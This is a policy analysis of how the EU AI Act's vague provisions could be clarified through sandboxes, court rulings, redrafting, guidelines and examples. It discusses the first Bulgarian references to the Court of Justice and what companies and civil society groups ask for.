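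In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests its system under an authority's supervision for a limited time before selling it, following a plan they have agreed on. Each member state must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others, and the AI Office may set one up for the systems it supervises. If a participant keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities may not fine it for breaching the Act, though it remains liable for any damage it causes.

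The software house that sells a recruitment program to a supermarket chain could use a sandbox to find out whether its third version, which lists matching applicants, is high-risk. The authority would see how the program works, whereas the assessors in the classification studies had to guess from a short description. However, the authority's final report becomes public only if the authority and the provider both agree. Competitors with the same question may therefore learn nothing, and authorities in other countries may answer it differently.

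*ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators should treat insights from regulatory sandboxes as public goods. It points out that the EU's data protection regulation could build on the principles of an older directive, whereas hardly anyone has experience of testing products for compliance with fundamental rights. If so, keeping a sandbox's results private wastes much of its value.

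None of the seven instruments gives a single company a quick answer that holds throughout the EU. In 2023 appliedAI called for a central European portal that would give fast and binding answers on unclear classifications. Under EU customs law, an importer can already ask for a ruling on a product's tariff heading that binds customs authorities in every member state, normally for three years. A similar procedure for AI systems would suit questions about a product's risk class. It would work less well for questions about manipulation, where the answer depends on what the product does to its users after release.

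### The first questions for the Court of Justice

Only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but it has to wait for a national court to refer a question. Leon Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identifies two Bulgarian references as the first to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. Both concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them. Smith argues that neither can succeed under Article 86 yet. The article has applied since August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply only from December 2027.

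Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes the first case, C-806/24, in which a telecoms company sued a customer over an unpaid phone bill. The customer argued that the company's automatic fee calculation fell under Article 86. In November 2024 the Sofia District Court referred 17 questions, some of them about consumer law. The Court of Justice may not need to interpret much of the Act to answer them, because phone billing is not on the list of high-risk uses and a program that only multiplies minutes by a tariff follows hand-written rules. A ruling that such a program is not an AI system would confirm the lower limit of the definition, but it would not clarify whether logistic regression falls within it.

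The second case, C-245/25, could settle more. In a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers, a court-appointed expert used software to prepare the report on which the judgment will rest. According to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026), which appears to describe the same case, the software simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The Sofia court asks whether such software is high-risk. Annex III covers systems intended for use by a judicial authority "or on their behalf" to help it research and interpret facts and law.

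EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* argues that a literal reading excludes the expert, who is not a judicial authority. But the risks of bias and error are the same whoever runs the software, because its output ends up in the same judgment. The Court could follow its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling on data protection, which held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly on" it. Applied to the expert's report, this test would make the outcome depend on how much the judge relies on the software, which would again be a matter of degree. If the Court explains "on their behalf", that may also help banks that look for money laundering, since a similar phrase caused many of the unclear cases in appliedAI's study.

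The Sofia court also asks how much the expert must explain. If the expert must explain the whole algorithm, courts could hardly use commercial software, because few vendors would disclose their algorithms. If the expert must explain only what the vendor discloses, the right to an explanation depends on the software licence.

Another of its ten questions, which could matter more than the rest, is whether national judges may ask the EU Court of Justice about provisions that do not yet apply. If they may, providers could get rulings on the high-risk duties before December 2027. Otherwise the first rulings on those duties are unlikely before 2029, because a dispute has to arise, reach a national court and wait for an answer from Luxembourg.

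### Writing it into the law

The case for putting concrete wording in the articles themselves is strong. Articles bind every court and authority in the EU, elected politicians vote on them, and anyone can read them for free in 24 languages. A company that follows a clear article also doesn't have to worry that a court will reject the rule, as a court might if an exception appeared only in guidelines.

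The 2026 amendment weakens the usual reply that legislation is too slow. According to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, the amendment entered into force only 250 days after the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. The Commission did not finish its guidelines on high-risk systems in that time. The legislators were in an unusual hurry because the high-risk duties would otherwise have applied from August 2026, so the next amendment may take longer.

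The classification studies of 2023 provide ideas for what to change. appliedAI proposed, for example, that the legislators should:

- use a European definition of "critical infrastructure" instead of national ones
- define "task", "evidence" and "criminal offence"
- explain whether a safety component has to be part of the product it protects
- concentrate the definition of a safety component on systems that are the main or only safeguard.

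The final Act adopted a European definition of critical infrastructure, which the Council had already put in its 2022 draft. Without it, the same route planner could have been high-risk in one country but not in another. German rules, for example, counted an intelligent transport system as critical infrastructure once it served 500,000 users, and another country could have chosen a different number. Redrafting worked well here because the doubt was about which of several existing definitions applied.

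"Task" is harder to define. appliedAI suggested that an instruction from an AI system should not count as a task if ignoring it has no negative consequences for the employee. This would exempt a route suggestion that a lorry driver is free to ignore. But an employer could declare all suggestions voluntary, record who follows them, and take this into account when deciding on promotions. To cover such cases, the definition would need another clause on indirect consequences.

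Later reform papers address more than single terms. In *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) propose definitions that match those in other EU laws, more rules for individual sectors, and performance-based criteria in place of "rigid or redundant provisions". Such criteria might make the Act easier to comply with but less concrete, since someone would have to decide how to measure performance and what result is good enough.

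### One definition, two mistakes

appliedAI's proposal on safety components shows what redrafting can and cannot achieve. Under the old text, a component qualified if it "fulfils a safety function" or if its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". appliedAI did not draft a replacement, but its idea could read: "a component that is the primary or sole safeguard against danger to persons or property".

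Suppose a mechanical lock keeps a lift's doors shut between floors, and an AI camera also checks the doors. Under the old text, the camera is high-risk because it has a safety function, even though the lock still protects everyone if the camera fails. A lift maker might leave the camera out to avoid the paperwork. The new text corrects this mistake by not classing the camera as high-risk, since the lock is the primary safeguard.

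Suppose two AI sensors monitor a boiler for escaping gas, each as the other's back-up. Neither is the primary or sole safeguard, so the new text exempts both, whereas the old text would have covered them. If each misses one leak in 100 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same leak only once in 10,000. But if they were trained on the same data, they may miss the same leaks, and then as many as one in 100 would go undetected.

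The legislators could add "alone or together with other AI systems" to the definition. That would cover the two sensors, but not a sensor backed up by a person, such as a caretaker with a poor sense of smell. Each correction makes the definition longer and still leaves doubt, though about rarer cases.

In 2026, the European Parliament and Council instead tied the safety function to the provider's intended purpose. Both gas sensors remain safety components under their text, which avoids the mistake in appliedAI's proposal. The door camera probably remains one too, because its maker sells it to prevent accidents, and in that case the amendment keeps the mistake in the old text.

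### A nine-hour limit that programmers can read in several ways

Numbers and defined terms do not remove all doubt either. Under Article 6(1) of an EU regulation from 2006, lorry drivers may drive for up to nine hours a day, or up to ten hours no more than twice a week. A digital tachograph in the lorry records driving and rest so that software can check compliance. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when programmers turn this article into code. Programmers can interpret terms such as "driving time" differently, even though the terms look clear and the regulation defines them. Courts in Spain, France and Germany have decided disputes over the driving-time rules.

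Suppose, for example, that a driver starts on Sunday evening, finishes on Monday morning and drives for nine and a half hours in between. She drives for nine and a half hours again on Wednesday and on Friday. The regulation defines a week as running from Monday to Sunday, and a driving day as the time between two rest periods, but these definitions alone do not settle which week the night shift belongs to. If the software counts it in the week it began, she has two long days in the new week, which is legal, but if it counts the shift in the week it ended, she has three, which is illegal.

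Legislators could publish the rule as program code or in another formal language. This would settle such questions for programmers, but most drivers and most members of parliament could not read it. Guintchev and colleagues recommend neither form.

A numeric limit on driving time leaves far fewer people in doubt than a duty to drive for a "reasonable" time would. However the limit is interpreted, a driver who spends six hours at the wheel every day complies with it, and one who drives for 14 hours breaks it. The same is true of the computing threshold for general-purpose models.

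### What companies and civil society ask for

In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, published an open letter asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules. The Commission at first refused, but four months later it proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

That autumn, Hacker and colleagues questioned companies and civil society groups in more detail. Their study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, draws on 15 interviews of about 40 to 55 minutes and a workshop with 15 participants. The companies ranged from small firms to large corporations in fields such as banking, healthcare and car making. Two researchers sorted the statements into themes without fixing the categories in advance.

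Most participants supported the Act's aims. Companies approved of the risk-based approach but had trouble applying it, especially when classifying a system or working out who in a supply chain was responsible for what. The researchers recorded an atmosphere of "uncertainty and fear". The reactions they list include avoiding high-risk products, "vague compliance" and "calculated non-compliance", which would worry both supporters and opponents of the Act.

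Civil society groups also wanted clearer rules, particularly on biometric surveillance, but warned against reopening the Act because they feared legislators would weaken it in the name of simplification. Both sides asked for timely guidance, harmonised standards and support from authorities.

The study had too few participants to show how common these views are. The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks, which may have affected who took part. Even so, companies and their critics agreed that guidance is needed, and providing it does not require amending the Act.

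Hacker and colleagues define simplification as clarification, not deregulation, but this distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their own short-term proposals include changes to enforcement deadlines. The 2026 amendment supports civil society's fear of deregulation. The original Article 4 required companies to ensure a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among their staff, but it was unclear what level was sufficient. The new article requires them only to support the development of AI literacy and states that they need not guarantee any specific level. This removes the uncertainty for companies, but only by removing the duty to reach a particular level.

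Clearer wording can also make a law stricter. A ban on emotional messages on cancellation pages would be easier to understand than the present ban on manipulation, and easier to enforce against companion apps. A redraft could strengthen or weaken protection, depending on who has the majority when legislators reopen the text. Groups that support the present Act therefore have reason to prefer guidelines, even if they dislike the Act's wording.

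### What the five disputed parts need

The five disputed parts of the Act differ in what would help a company apply their open terms:

| Part of the Act | Sharper text | Examples | Value judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of an AI system | Whether logistic regression and hand-written expert rules count | Borderline data processing | Hardly any |
| Manipulation ban | Whether a likely effect on behaviour is enough, and whether small losses add up | Companion apps, online shops, games | How much pressure a seller may use |
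| High-risk classification | Back-ups and the limits of a "product" | Tasks that qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption | How much influence on a decision is harmless |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Limits for particular uses, where experts agree | Ways to test data and accuracy | Which errors are acceptable, and who bears them |
| General-purpose models | An updated threshold and a rule for changing it | Published reasons for decisions on rebuttals | How much systemic risk is acceptable |

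The case for more precise wording is clearest for the definition of an AI system. Legislators have already put credit scoring on the high-risk list, so they only need to state that regression counts as AI. A court could also rule that it does, but banks would have to wait for a suitable case.

Examples are more useful than a complete list for the Article 6(3) exemption, because office tasks vary too much to list them all. They work best in pairs that differ in one respect, such as a search tool that finds words in CVs and one that interprets them. The manipulation ban needs examples too, but they must describe the messages, the users and the losses.

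Other laws can also reduce reliance on the Act's vague terms. Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that on 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act covering manipulative web design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. Companies and authorities may have less need to argue about "appreciably" in the AI Act if the final text of the Digital Fairness Act names specific practices.

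For general-purpose models, the Commission can update the threshold itself. It could also publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting a rebuttal, with business secrets removed, without any change to the law. Neither step would settle how much help with a cyberattack a model may give before its risk becomes unacceptable.

The duties for high-risk systems depend most on value judgements. Legislators could, for example, allow a recruitment program to overlook at most 2% of the suitable applicants in any group. Every provider would understand that rule, but legislators would have to explain why they chose 2% rather than 1%, and why the same limit applies to every group. At present, each provider makes that choice in its own risk-management file, which rejected applicants normally cannot read.
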